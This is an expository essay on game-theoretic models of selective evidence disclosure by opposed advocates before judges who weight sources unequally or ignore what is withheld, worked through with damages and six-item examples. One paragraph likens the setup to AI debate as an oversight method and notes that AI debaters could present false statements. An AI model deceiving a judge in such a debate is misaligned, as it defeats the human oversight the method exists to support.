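# Selective disclosure by opposed advocates before a judge who favours some sources

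## The disclosure game and the ways a judge can be biased

Selective disclosure means showing some of the true evidence one holds and withholding the rest. Lawyers do this when they choose exhibits, and lobbyists do it when they circulate the studies that help their client. Economists model it as a game in which two parties who want opposite decisions each choose what evidence to show a third party, the judge, who decides. They study how close that decision comes to the one the judge would have made after seeing all the evidence. The answer depends partly on the judge, who may trust one side's evidence more than the other's or lean towards one decision before seeing any evidence.

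The two parties who choose which evidence to show are advocates, meaning that each wants to move the verdict in one fixed direction regardless of the evidence. The judge is the person, jury or computer model that reaches the verdict from the evidence they show.

### How the game runs

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, set out a version simple enough to write down in full.

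1. There is an unknown fact, for instance the true size of a loss.
2. Chance produces a stock of evidence, a finite set of items that each bear on the fact. In a damages case the items might be separate estimates of the loss.
3. The advocates look at the evidence. One wants the highest possible verdict and the other the lowest. They need not know the fact itself, only whether an item would push the verdict up or down.
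4. Both choose at the same moment which items to show, so neither can react to the other's selection. (In common law trials the defendant usually presents second, so this is a simplification.)
5. The judge sees those items and gives a verdict. In Cao and Sun's model it is a weighted average of the items on display and a starting value.

Suppose there are four estimates of a loss, in thousands of dollars. The claimant controls the estimates of 90 and 40, the defendant controls those of 60 and 20, and the judge has no starting value and averages the estimates she sees. If she saw all four, she would award 52.5. But the claimant withholds the 40 because it would lower the award, and the defendant withholds the 60 because it would raise it. The judge therefore sees only 90 and 20, and awards 55.

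At that point neither side wants to change anything. If the claimant added the 40, the award would fall to 50, and if the defendant added the 60, it would rise to about 56.7. Either side would do even worse by withdrawing the one item it has shown. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their own choice while the other's stays the same. It is a prediction of what self-interested players will end up choosing, and it doesn't imply that they have agreed or that the result is fair.

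The example is also a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one advocate gains the other loses. An extra thousand dollars for the claimant is a thousand less for the defendant. Real disputes can depart from this. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) includes a criminal case in which the jury convicts if it puts the probability of guilt at 0.9 or more, acquits at 0.3 or less, and otherwise fails to reach a verdict. A mistrial leaves the prosecutor and defence attorney jointly worse off than either a conviction or an acquittal would, so they share an interest in avoiding it. The expense of preparing evidence has a similar effect, since the money one side spends does not go to the other. Small departures need not invalidate the analysis. When both advocates know all the evidence and showing it costs nothing, Cao and Sun's account of the equilibrium requires only that one side always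 prefers a higher verdict and the other a lower one.

### Withholding and lying

Everything above assumes verifiable evidence, which an advocate can withhold but cannot forge or alter. In Kartik, Lee and Suen's *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), a party who holds a piece of information can only disclose it or send nothing. The usual justification is that others can check the item, and that a party caught in a false report would face a heavy penalty. Economists call claims that nobody can check "cheap talk", and results for one kind of communication do not automatically apply to the other.

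The restriction still allows advocates to mislead the judge. One everyday example in *Strategic Argumentation* is an academic author who would never fabricate results but may present them selectively. Each item can be accurate while the collection misleads, as happened slightly with the award of 55. Silence is also hard to interpret, because in Kartik and colleagues' model a party with no evidence cannot prove that it has none, so the judge cannot distinguish it from a party that is withholding evidence.

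Withholding information is not always permitted. In January 2015, the American road safety regulator fined Honda 70 million dollars for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Kartik and colleagues cite this fine and treat such penalties as a cost of concealment. In the plainest version of the game, an advocate who hides an item loses only the influence it would have had.

### The full-evidence verdict

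Selection distorts a verdict when it moves it away from the full-evidence verdict, which is the one the judge would reach if she saw every item and weighted each without favour. In the example, the full-evidence verdict is 52.5. This is a better standard than the fact itself because disclosure can't correct a mistake that all the evidence shares. If all four estimates came from surveyors who made the same mistake, the judge would be wrong even if she saw them all.

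Selective disclosure can do better than the full-evidence verdict, but only by accident. If the true loss happened to be 55, the award in the example would be exactly right and the full-evidence verdict slightly wrong. But neither advocate is rewarded for accuracy, and they would have shown the same two items had the true loss been 45.

Grofman and Wales (1999), in *Modeling Juror Bias*, define a correct verdict for juries in a similar way. The juror should convict when the evidence supports guilt and acquit otherwise, which they stress is not the same as convicting the guilty. However, they consider only the evidence presented at trial, while the full-evidence verdict also takes into account evidence the advocates withheld.

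The gap between this standard and the fact can narrow as the stock of items grows. Cao and Sun assume that the items are individually noisy but right on average, in which case the average of a complete stock approaches the fact. If the items share an error, the average does not approach the fact even as the stock grows.

Cao and Sun's own benchmark corrects for withheld evidence but keeps whatever weights the two sides' evidence carried. A judge who trusts the claimant twice as much as the defendant would still do so with every document in front of her, so her verdict would match that benchmark and still favour the claimant. The full-evidence verdict corrects for both the withholding and the favour.

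### Four departures from an ideal judge

Courts have traditionally looked for juror bias in a personal stake, a mind already made up or exposure to prejudicial publicity. Grofman and Wales examine another conception, which they take from Edward Schwartz and Warren Schwartz. On this view, a biased juror gives the evidence for guilt more or less weight than the median juror in a fully representative pool would. Such a juror may know nothing of the case beforehand, hold no opinion about it and listen attentively throughout. The bias is in how the juror weighs evidence, so it has no effect until some evidence is presented.

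Grofman and Wales do not accept this as the legal test of an impartial jury, since nearly everyone would fail it to some degree. They think it describes well what lawyers look for when they strike jurors from the panel. For the disclosure game its use is that it separates two things that ordinary speech runs together, and Cao and Sun's averaging rule puts them in different places:

verdict = (η·a₀ + Σ vᵢxᵢ) / (η + Σ vᵢ)

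Here a₀ is the starting value, η is its weight, each xᵢ is a displayed item, and vᵢ is its weight. In Cao and Sun's model, an institution sets the item weights by allotting exposure to the two sides, but the same formula can describe a judge whose own sympathies determine the weights.

A prior leaning is a tilt toward one verdict before the judge has seen any evidence. The formula represents it with a₀ and η. A juror has a prior leaning if he assumes, before the first witness, that anyone the police bring to trial is probably guilty. If the judge in the damages case started from 80 and gave that figure the weight of a single estimate, she would reach 58 instead of 52.5 after seeing all four estimates. How firmly she holds the opinion matters as much as what it is. At the trial of Aaron Burr, as Grofman and Wales recount, Chief Justice John Marshall distinguished light impressions, which may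 yield to testimony, from "strong and deep impressions which will close the mind against testimony". In the formula, η is small for light impressions and very large for strong ones.

Presenter weight, which belongs to the vᵢ, is the factor by which the judge multiplies an item because of who presents it. A juror who discounts a document handed up by a defence lawyer, believing that defence lawyers are shysters, applies a presenter weight below one. Courts try to rule this out. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for civil juries in the federal courts of the western United States, jurors should decide on all the evidence "regardless of which party presented it". A committee of judges drafts these model instructions, and the Ninth Circuit does not adopt them as definitive (Ninth Circuit, 2025).

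Origin weight is also a factor on the item, but it depends on where the item came from, not on who presents it. A juror applies origin weight if they believe a police officer over a bystander no matter which side called the officer. When the defence puts a police log in evidence, the log still originates with the police even though the defence presents it. The Illinois Courts' jury instruction *Law Enforcement Identification Opinion Evidence* (2018) addresses origin weight in a narrow setting. When an officer identifies someone from a video or photograph, it directs jurors to draw no inference from the fact that the witness is an officer.

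The remaining departure, selection naivety, favours nobody in particular. A selection-naive judge treats the items she is shown as if nobody had selected them. If she hears three supportive expert reports, she does not consider how many others the party commissioned. Cao and Sun assume such a judge, who averages what she sees and infers nothing from what is missing. They support the assumption with experiments in which people corrected too little for selection, but concede that correcting too little is not the same as not correcting at all. A sceptical judge also draws conclusions from what an advocate did not show. To do so, she needs some knowledge of what the advocate might have had, though Milgrom and Roberts found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that sharply opposed advocates can reduce the need for such sophistication. Scepticism can also lead to mistakes.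 In one of Grofman and Wales's examples, a juror takes a defendant's decision not to testify as a sign of probable guilt.

Judges can also go wrong in ways this list leaves out. Grofman and Wales count a misplaced threshold for conviction as a separate error, and they show that inconsistency can do more damage than bias. When evidence falls just short of proof, a juror who slightly overrates it every time may still acquit reliably, while a juror who is accurate on average but erratic will convict more often. The disclosure models mostly leave out this inconsistency and assume the judge follows a fixed rule.

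### When weighting by source is not bias

Unequal weights are a fault only where they fail to match real differences in reliability. If one laboratory mislabels a tenth of its samples and another almost none, a judge who treats their reports alike is making a mistake. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes research on argument which holds that Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, often requires attention to the source. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* separates which way a source leans, how strongly it leans, and how much it knows. Cross-examination can reveal how reliable a witness is during a trial, and *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* treats that information as evidence in its own right. Some legal systems built a source weight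 into their rules. Ancient Athens, one of the cases in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, barred hearsay altogether, which amounts to giving it an origin weight of zero.

For the same reason, an instruction to weigh all witnesses equally can introduce error. Johnson (2017), in *Bias in Blue*, objects to instructions that tell jurors to treat police testimony like any other. Judges give these instructions partly to counter excessive trust in the police, but Johnson argues that they also stop jurors from considering the motives officers may have to shade their testimony to win a conviction. Whether she is right depends on how reliable police witnesses are, which an instruction to weigh them equally does not establish.

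Presenter weight is harder to justify than origin weight. Presenting a verifiable item does not change it, so a bank statement is as accurate from the defence as from the prosecution. The advocate did choose the item, which is a reason to ask, as the sceptical judge does, what other evidence there was. But it is not obviously a reason to trust the bank statement less.

### One stock of evidence or two

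So far each advocate has controlled a separate stock of evidence. If they share one stock instead, either can show what the other hides. In the damages case, both sides would then have all four estimates. The claimant shows 90 and 60, the defendant shows 40 and 20, and the judge, who counts each estimate once, awards the full-evidence 52.5. Neither side can improve on this. If the claimant held back the 60, for example, the award would drop to 50. The evidence and the judge are the same as before, so the 2,500-dollar difference in the award comes entirely from who may show which estimates.

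A party can know about an item without having the right to show it. Cao and Sun illustrate this with two research organisations that can read each other's completed studies in confidence, though each can publish only its own. They share the same knowledge but hold separate stocks of evidence. In Kartik and colleagues' model, knowledge is separate too, because each party receives its own private signal, or none, and cannot see the other's. They note that most earlier work on several senders gave the informed ones identical information. Litigation lies somewhere in between. Discovery, the exchange of documents before trial, usually lets either side use what the other has handed over, but a party's own unpublished expert opinions may remain unavailable to the other side.

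The effect of a presenter weight also depends on whether the advocates have separate stocks or a shared one. With separate stocks, only one advocate can present each item, so distrust of an advocate applies to everything that advocate controls, and an observer may be unable to tell it from distrust of the items' origin. With a shared stock, the same document can count for more or less depending on who presents it.

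AI debate has much the same structure as the disclosure game. AI safety researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose answers are hard to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human or another model judges between them. Their evidence may be passages from a document or steps in a proof, and if both have read the same document, they share a stock of evidence. Unlike advocates in the disclosure game, AI debaters can also say something false, so the rule against forgery holds only as far as the judge can check what they present.

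## What opposed advocates achieve before an impartial judge

Even a single advocate may end up showing a judge all the evidence, including items that damage his own case, if she is sceptical and knows what evidence exists. Economists call this unravelling.

### One advocate and a sceptical judge

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. A careful customer might wonder about the models the salesman left out. Milgrom calls such situations persuasion games, in which sellers provide verifiable information to influence what buyers do.

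Suppose every furnace comes with a test certificate scoring it from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common. Each point is worth $1,000 to the buyer, who pays whatever she expects the furnace to be worth. The seller can show the certificate or withhold it, and the buyer knows he has one.

If the buyer took silence to mean an average furnace, she would pay a silent seller 3,000 dollars. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by showing their certificates, so the silent ones would be those with a 1, 2 or 3, whose furnaces are worth 2,000 dollars on average. Once she lowers her offer to 2,000, a seller with a 3 gains by showing his certificate. The silent sellers now have a 1 or a 2, so her offer falls to 1,500, and sellers with a 2 show theirs as well. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and they get 1,000 dollars, the same as if they had shown their certificates.

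A sceptical buyer can skip these rounds by treating a missing certificate as a 1 from the start, which gives every seller with a better score a reason to produce the certificate. The same reasoning applies to an advocate with several items. If a judge knows that a party commissioned five expert reports but sees only three, she assumes the other two are as bad for that party as they could be.

This requires the judge to know a lot. She must know that the evidence exists, since silence might otherwise be innocent. She must know what the worst possible item would be. She must also know what the advocate wants, since a homeowner disputing a property tax bill would hide a high valuation and a homeowner trying to sell would hide a low one.

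Showing evidence must also be cheap. If producing the certificate cost the seller 600 dollars, the process would stop one step early. A seller with a 2 would net 1,400 dollars by showing it and 1,500 by staying silent, so the buyer could no longer tell a 2 from a 1.

### When a second advocate helps

Unravelling is one reason Milgrom and Roberts doubted the conventional view that competition is needed to bring out all the relevant information. They found that one interested party may be enough when the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the facts that matter and what the parties want.

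They found that competition is not generally sufficient for a judge who lacks that sophistication or knowledge. Suppose two makers of gas furnaces compete for a customer choosing between gas and electric heating, and both know of a fault common to all gas furnaces. They may compete hard on price and efficiency, but neither wants to mention the fault. If the customer takes their brochures at face value, adding a third gas furnace maker would not help her either.

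When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and sophistication. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) show that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in each state (the unknown facts), there is a sender who wants that state known. Two advocates who want opposite verdicts and hold the same evidence meet this condition. If the verdict differs from the one the full evidence would produce, it is too high for one advocate or too low for the other, and the one it hurts can show the judge the missing evidence. The judge therefore does not need to suspect that anything has been withheld.

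Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusion for a decision-maker who is trying to advance the parties' own welfare, such as an arbitrator dividing an estate among heirs. Suppose no alternative is better for every heir than the choice she would make with full information. If she is about to choose something else, at least one heir will prefer the informed choice and have a reason to speak up, unless all the heirs are indifferent.

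In other settings they found that competition and sceptical judgment are enough only when combined. A furnace buyer who has never thought about noise cannot be suspicious of a brochure that leaves it out. Once one maker advertises a quiet furnace, she knows that noise ratings exist, and if she is sceptical she can infer that a rival who does not publish one makes a noisy furnace.

Extra advocates can even leave the judge worse off when evidence is burdensome to present. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that two people who start with different opinions each expect better evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to their own view. An advocate with favourable evidence therefore expects other people's evidence to bring the judge round to some extent anyway, which gives him less reason to take on the burden of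 presenting his own. As a result, each advocate discloses less when the others disclose more. Where the burden falls on concealment instead, as it did for Honda, additional sources encourage disclosure, because a party hiding bad news expects the other evidence to reveal it in part and so gains less by hiding it.

### Six items of evidence

How well opposed advocates can make up for a judge's lack of scepticism depends on which evidence each advocate can access. For example, suppose a judge scores six items of evidence as +2, +2, +1, −3, −2 and −1, where positive items favour advocate A and negative items favour advocate B. The judge is selection-naive and impartial. She starts from zero, counts each item once at face value whoever presents it, and finds for A if the total is positive and for B if it is negative. The six items sum to −1, so she would find for B if she saw all the evidence.

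If both advocates can draw on the same stock, each shows every item that favours their own side, as in the damages case. The total is 5 − 6 = −1, so B correctly wins.

If the stock is split between the two advocates, A might control +2, +2 and −3, while B controls +1, −2 and −1. A then hides the −3, and B hides the +1.

| Who can show what | A shows | B shows | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
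| Shared stock | +2, +2, +1 | −3, −2, −1 | −1 | B (correct) |
| Separate stocks | +2, +2 | −2, −1 | +1 | A (wrong) |

The judge is as impartial as before, and every item she sees is genuine. She gets the wrong answer because the one person who wanted the most important item hidden was the person who held it.

The size of the error follows from what each side conceals:

visible total = full total + (damage A hides) − (damage B hides)

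In the example, that is −1 + 3 − 1 = +1. If both sides had hidden equally damaging material, the omissions would have cancelled and the judge would have reached the right total from an incomplete record. When opposed advocates hold separate stocks of evidence, the judge can therefore reach the right verdict by luck, but unequal omissions favour the side that hides more damaging material.

There are 64 ways to divide the six items between the two advocates. B still wins in 32 of them, A wins in 22, and the total is zero in 10. Adding more evidence does not necessarily help. If every item had a second, independent copy held by the same side, the full total would be −2 and the visible total +2.

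Giving B access to a single document, the −3, would be enough to correct the verdict. He would show it, and the total would drop to −2. That slightly overstates his case, since he is still hiding the +1. This is a good argument for discovery, and it suggests that discovery matters most where one side alone holds material that would hurt it badly.

A sceptical judge might have managed without it if she knew that each advocate held three items and how bad an item could be. She would notice that each had shown only two and assume the worst about the third. Through this unravelling, each advocate would end up disclosing all three, whatever the other disclosed.

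### Rivals who can report only on themselves

Separate access can do more damage than this. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, competition between two drug companies leaves consumers with no information, whereas the companies would have informed them fully if they had colluded.

Each company makes one drug, which has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if they think it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either publish nothing or let every consumer find out how well its drug would work for them. It wants to maximise its share of consumers.

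| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

The first figure in each cell is company 1's share. A company does better by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does. It gets 25 per cent instead of 20 if the rival publishes nothing, and 40 instead of 34 if the rival publishes. Publishing wins a company some cautious customers, but it also tells 80 per cent of consumers that the drug will not work well for them, and those who always buy something go to the rival. So neither company publishes, and each gets 25 per cent. If they colluded, both would publish and each would get 34 per cent.

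Although the consumers in this example are not naive, they cannot treat silence as bad news. Each company chooses its policy before it has any private information about how its drug will perform, so its silence reveals nothing about the drug.

If each company could also report on the other's drug, each would instead want to publish the rival's results, and full revelation would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this into a condition they call Blackwell-connectedness. It holds if each party, whatever the others do, can produce alone any outcome that is more informative than what the others reveal and that all the parties could produce together. They prove that competition never leaves the judge with strictly less information than collusion would, whatever the parties' preferences, if and only if this condition holds.

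The theorem does not establish whether the judge should prefer competition or collusion when each brings out facts that the other does not. It also applies only to parties who move at the same time. If they speak in turn, someone may withhold a fact he would like known because he expects it to provoke the others into revealing more.

### Why neither side can beat full revelation

The case for competition is stronger when the advocates' interests are exactly opposed. Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui give a short argument for it in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*. In their model, each advocate chooses and commissions an experiment, meaning any study or test whose result bears on the state, rather than starting with a stock of items. Advocates don't know in advance how their experiments will turn out, and they cannot hide disappointing results because the judge sees both the design and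 the result. The judge is fully rational and updates her beliefs correctly.

Suppose the judge starts with a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 0.6 or more. A prosecutor with no opponent could commission a test that proves some innocent defendants innocent and leaves the probability of guilt at exactly 0.6 for everyone else. The judge would then convict half of all defendants, though only 30 per cent are guilty.

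If the defence can commission tests too, the conviction rate in equilibrium must be 30 per cent, the same as under full revelation. A test that settled the question completely would produce that rate, and either side can commission one whatever the other does. The prosecutor therefore never has to accept a lower rate, and the defence never has to accept a higher one.

This fixes how often each side wins, but not how much the judge learns. A civil judge might award damages in proportion to her belief, giving 30,000 dollars at a probability of 0.3 and 100,000 at certainty. A study might move her belief up or down, but before anyone knows the result, its expected effect is zero. If she starts at 0.3, the average award is therefore 30,000 dollars whatever the advocates commission. They have no reason to care what she learns, so commissioning nothing and full revelation are both equilibria.

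To rule this out, Ravindran and Cui add a condition that they call global nonlinearity. It requires that, for every pair of states, at least one advocate's payoff departs from a straight line as the judge's belief moves from certainty about one state to certainty about the other. Every equilibrium fully reveals the state if this condition holds, but some equilibria do not if it fails. They regard straight-line payoffs as an exception that a slight change in payoffs would remove. The example of the criminal judge meets the condition because the prosecutor's payoff jumps when the judge's belief reaches 0.6.

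The jump lets the prosecutor exploit any remaining doubt. Suppose that the defence's test always leaves some doubt and that its most favourable result cuts the odds of guilt to a quarter of what they were. The prosecutor can commission a stricter test than before, one that clears most innocent defendants and leaves everyone else at odds of six to one of being guilty. Even the defence's best result then lowers the odds only to 1.5 to one, a probability of 0.6, and the judge convicts. The prosecutor wins 35 per cent of cases. The defence could have held her to 30 per cent by revealing everything, so its test cannot be part of an equilibrium. A similar argument rules out tests that leave doubt only some of the time.

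A judge who chooses from a short list of verdicts learns enough to choose the one she would have chosen had she known the state, except in special cases where someone is indifferent between verdicts. She may not learn every detail, but the details she misses would not change her decision.

The result also extends to some less simple cases. If the advocates' interests are close to zero-sum, every equilibrium is close to fully revealing. The result still holds when a third party with its own interests is added, provided that two of the parties are exactly opposed and meet the nonlinearity condition. It also holds if the advocates have some private information at the start, as a defence lawyer might about her client, so long as that information falls short of near-certainty.

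The result depends on what the advocates can investigate. If they have only a very limited set of experiments, it fails, and zero-sum competition can reduce the information the judge gets. But Ravindran and Cui find that the set need not be large. It can be enough for each advocate to have one kind of study, subject to a mild technical condition, and to be free to repeat it as often as he likes. A lobbyist who controls only the sample size can still reveal as much as he wants, because a big enough sample leaves almost no doubt.

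In the six-item example with separate stocks, the advocates are exactly opposed, but B does not have this power. He wants the judge to see everything, because he would then win, but he cannot show an item that only A controls. Opposed interests give somebody a reason to reveal the truth, but if parties disclose items they already hold, he also needs access to the items that would reveal it.

### When the reply can obscure

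All of these results assume that once an item is in front of the judge, it stays there. Gentzkow and Kamenica state explicitly that no sender in their model can drown out what others have revealed, for instance by sending many useless messages. Real advocates sometimes try to do this. A party to a lawsuit may bury an important document among thousands of irrelevant ones, and a politician may answer a damaging report with a joke about its author.

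Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, examine what happens when this is possible. An accuser speaks first and a respondent second. Each citizen in the audience supports the accuser if the case against the respondent seems stronger than that citizen's personal threshold. Both speakers line up experts and write scripts before they know the state, and they cannot improvise during the debate.

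The respondent can only add to what the audience has learned in a constructive debate, while in a toxic debate he can only reduce it, by casting doubt on the accuser's evidence or making her seem not worth listening to. In the model, toxic argument is noise that keeps the audience from making out everything the accuser revealed, though the respondent does not forge anything.

When the parties' interests are zero-sum, the difference between the constructive and toxic debates is as large as it could be. The constructive debate has an equilibrium in which the audience learns the state, and the toxic debate has one in which it learns nothing. This large a difference is not obvious in advance, because an accuser who expects her opponent to obscure the issue might compensate by revealing more.

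The first result holds for the reason Ravindran and Cui give. Either party can reveal everything, so neither can do better or worse than under full revelation. In a toxic debate, either party can instead make sure that the audience learns nothing, the accuser by saying nothing informative and the respondent by obscuring whatever the accuser says. Neither can therefore do better or worse than if the audience had learned nothing. The respondent obscures any truth that would help the accuser, and the accuser never brings up any that would help the respondent.

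Neither who speaks first nor how strongly the audience initially favours one side matters. As in the simultaneous game, the argument determines the payoffs more precisely than it determines the information revealed. To show that these are the only possible outcomes, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk need further assumptions about how citizens' thresholds are distributed and how much the parties value each extra supporter.

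Some of these results carry over to parties whose interests are not exactly opposed. If both parties are risk-averse about their support, a toxic debate still has an equilibrium that reveals nothing, while a constructive debate typically reveals something unless both parties prefer the audience to stay ignorant. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk suggest that this may help explain why democracies are often poor at finding the truth, but a model with two speakers and one exchange is limited support for so broad a claim. Their general comparison is better supported. Except where both debates give the parties the same expected payoffs, a toxic debate is never more informative than a constructive one.

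Research on organisations also supports letting opposed parties answer each other in the open. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) considers agents who can distort information at a cost, for example a manager who diverts staff from productive work to fabricate data. Consulting agents with opposed interests publicly, one after the other, is the only way of consulting such agents that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal. This needs no mediator, and nobody has to commit to a strategy in advance, whereas Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's speakers do. The result is some evidence that the value of opposition does not depend entirely on the ban on forgery, at least where forgery is expensive.

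Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk are wary of the obvious remedy for the harm done by toxic replies, a moderator who allows only constructive ones. Somebody would have to decide what counts as toxic, and they find the idea of a government or an appointed committee doing so frightening. They place more hope in competition between social platforms, and mention audio networks where moderators often let one person speak at a time and can ban people who become abusive.

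## What changes when evidence is weighted by its presenter

When opposed advocates drew on the same six items of evidence, they led an impartial judge to the right verdict, because B's 6 points beat A's 5. That result depended on her counting their points equally. If she trusts one advocate more than the other, she can reach the wrong verdict even with a complete record.

### Gross evidence and net evidence

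Suppose the judge multiplies the weight of A's evidence by w and leaves B's unchanged. The total is then 5w − 6, so A wins once w exceeds 1.2. If she finds A's lawyer somewhat more credible and gives his exhibits a quarter more weight, she wrongly decides for A, by 6.25 to 6, even though she has seen every item.

This assumes that an item presented by both sides counts at the higher of the two weights. If it counted at the weight of whoever presented it first, B could reduce the weight of A's best documents by presenting them before A did.

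The same favour does less harm if it depends on an item's source rather than its presenter. Suppose that +2, +2 and −3 came from A's files and +1, −2 and −1 from B's, and that both advocates can still present all six. A's files add up to +1 and B's to −2. If the judge multiplies everything from A's files by w, the total is w − 2, so she wrongly finds for A only if she trusts A's files more than twice as much as B's.

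These two thresholds come from arithmetic on an invented example, not from a published model, but they differ for a general reason. A weight on A's files multiplies the −3 as well as the two +2s, so it multiplies the net evidence in those files. A weight on A's presentations does not multiply the −3, because A leaves it for B to present. Since each advocate presents only what helps him, a presenter weight multiplies all the evidence for the favoured side and none of the evidence against it.

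The gap between the origin weight and the presenter weight needed to change the verdict widens in longer cases. Suppose the stock also contains a +10 and a −10, both from A's files. The full total is still −1 and the net value of A's files is still +1, so an origin weight must still exceed 2 to change the verdict. But A now presents 15 points and B presents 16, so a presenter weight of 1.07 is enough. When both sides have a lot of strong evidence, the gross totals can be many times larger than the margin between them, and a slight preference for one advocate can decide the case.

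Civil jury instructions like the Ninth Circuit's, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois has given in similar words, bar jurors from giving evidence more or less weight because of who presented it, but let them believe one company's records over another's. By the arithmetic above, the habit they forbid is the more damaging of the two, though the arithmetic doesn't show whether jurors can follow the instructions.

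With separate stocks, where the two kinds of weight coincide, A shows 4 points and B shows 3, so A wins unless the judge gives his items less than three quarters of the weight of B's. If both had disclosed everything in their files, A would have needed a judge who trusted his files more than twice as much as B's. Separate stocks therefore make an origin weight as powerful as a presenter weight, because A withholds the −3 that would have limited the origin weight's effect.

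### A judge who averages

Adding up points suits a case with two possible verdicts. Cao and Sun model verdicts on a scale, such as an award of damages or an estimate of a drug's effect, and calculate exactly how far unequal weights move them.

An upward advocate, who wants a high verdict, and a downward advocate, who wants a low one, each have their own evidence and know what the other has. The selection-naive judge takes a weighted average of the items shown and a starting value, which gives her a verdict even if neither side shows anything. Cao and Sun prove that a Bayesian would use exactly this rule if she believed that the items had independent, normally distributed errors and that the advocates chose what to show without regard to its contents. An item's weight then represents how precise she thinks it is. If she gives one item nine times the weight of another, she treats it as nine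 independent confirmations.

In the paper, an editor who compiles a panel of studies might set these weights by deciding how prominent each slot will be. The editor gives the upward advocate's studies a share r of the total exposure and the downward advocate's studies the remaining 1 − r, before anyone knows what the studies will find. If an advocate withholds a study, its slot stays empty and no other study gains its exposure. So r is the share of the total exposure that the upward advocate would fill if he showed everything, and his share of what the judge sees may be quite different.

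Cao and Sun always treat r as exposure, but the same formula can be interpreted as describing a judge's bias. If both sides hold equally many items, a judge with r = 0.6 gives each upward item one and a half times the weight of a downward item, and a judge with r = 0.9 gives it nine times the weight. The rule about empty slots still applies, because a judge who weights each item has nothing to weight when an item is missing.

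Psychologists have used similar formulas for individual judgment. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) describe a relative-weight averaging model, in which a person values an object by averaging the estimates of several sources, weighted by credibility. When the person trusts one source more, the relative weight of the others falls, just as raising r lowers 1 − r. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, tested mathematical models of source credibility in five experiments in which people valued hypothetical used cars. The estimates came from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral sources, who varied in mechanical expertise. This work makes it reasonable to model a person's trust as a weight on a source, but the car experiments don't separate presenter weight from origin weight, because the person who examined the car also reported on it.

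### How both sides come to use the same cutoff

Let the current verdict be a, and let V be the total weight behind it, including that of the starting value. If an advocate adds an item with value xᵢ and weight vᵢ, the verdict changes by

vᵢ(xᵢ − a) / (V + vᵢ)

The denominator is always positive, so the direction of the change depends only on whether the item lies above or below the current verdict, and the item's weight affects only the size of the change. The upward advocate gains by showing an item above the verdict or withdrawing one below it, and the downward advocate gains by doing the opposite.

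The complication is that the verdict by which they classify their items is itself the result of what they show. Cao and Sun resolve this with a balance equation. For any possible verdict c, add up how far each side's useful items could pull the judge away from it. The verdict settles where the pulls are equal:

η(a₀ − c) + Σ₁ vᵢ(xᵢ − c)⁺ = Σ₂ vᵢ(c − xᵢ)⁺

The first term is the pull of the starting value a₀, which has weight η. The sum Σ₁ runs over the upward advocate's items and Σ₂ over the downward advocate's. The superscript ⁺ sets negative differences to zero, which removes the items an advocate would rather hide.

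An award of 55 satisfies this equation in the damages case, where the claimant holds estimates of 90 and 40 and the defendant holds estimates of 60 and 20. The claimant's 90 is 35 above the award and the defendant's 20 is 35 below it, so the two offset each other. The claimant hides the 40 because disclosing it would lower the award, and the defendant hides the 60 because disclosing it would raise the award.

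The balance equation has only one solution, because the upward pulls shrink and the downward pulls grow as c rises. If neither advocate can improve on his choice, the upward advocate must be showing every item he has above the verdict and none below it, and the downward advocate must be doing the reverse. A verdict with that property satisfies the equation, so all equilibria in which neither advocate randomizes produce the same verdict.

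Cao and Sun show that advocates gain nothing by choosing at random which items to show. A claimant who shows only the 90 gets at least 55 whatever the defendant does, since the defendant's four options would produce awards of 90, 75, 55 and 56.7. A defendant who shows only the 20 keeps the award at 55 or less whatever the claimant does. Neither will accept a worse result than he can guarantee, so every equilibrium gives 55. The same reasoning works for any finite collection of items and any set of positive weights. Advocates can freely show or withhold only items exactly at the cutoff, and showing them does not change the verdict.

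The effect of a bias is well defined here because, for a given set of items, each set of weights leads to one verdict. In many games with several equilibria, by contrast, an analyst who changes one parameter cannot tell whether the outcome moved because of the change or because the players switched to another equilibrium.

If the judge gives the claimant's estimates twice the weight of the defendant's, the award rises from 55 to 65. The defendant now shows the 60 as well as the 20, because the 60 would have raised an award of 55 but lowers an award of 65. The claimant's 90 is 25 above the new award and counts twice, so its pull of 50 balances the combined pull of the 60 and the 20, which are 5 and 45 below.

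If both sides had shown all four estimates, the same judge would have awarded about 56.7 instead of the impartial 52.5, and her bias would have cost the defendant about 4,200 dollars. When the parties choose what to show, her bias raises the award from 55 to 65 and costs the defendant 10,000 dollars. The reason is much the same as in the six-item case: under full disclosure, her bias also doubles the weight of the claimant's damaging estimate of 40, which does not happen if the claimant can hide it.

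### Equal shares and large stocks

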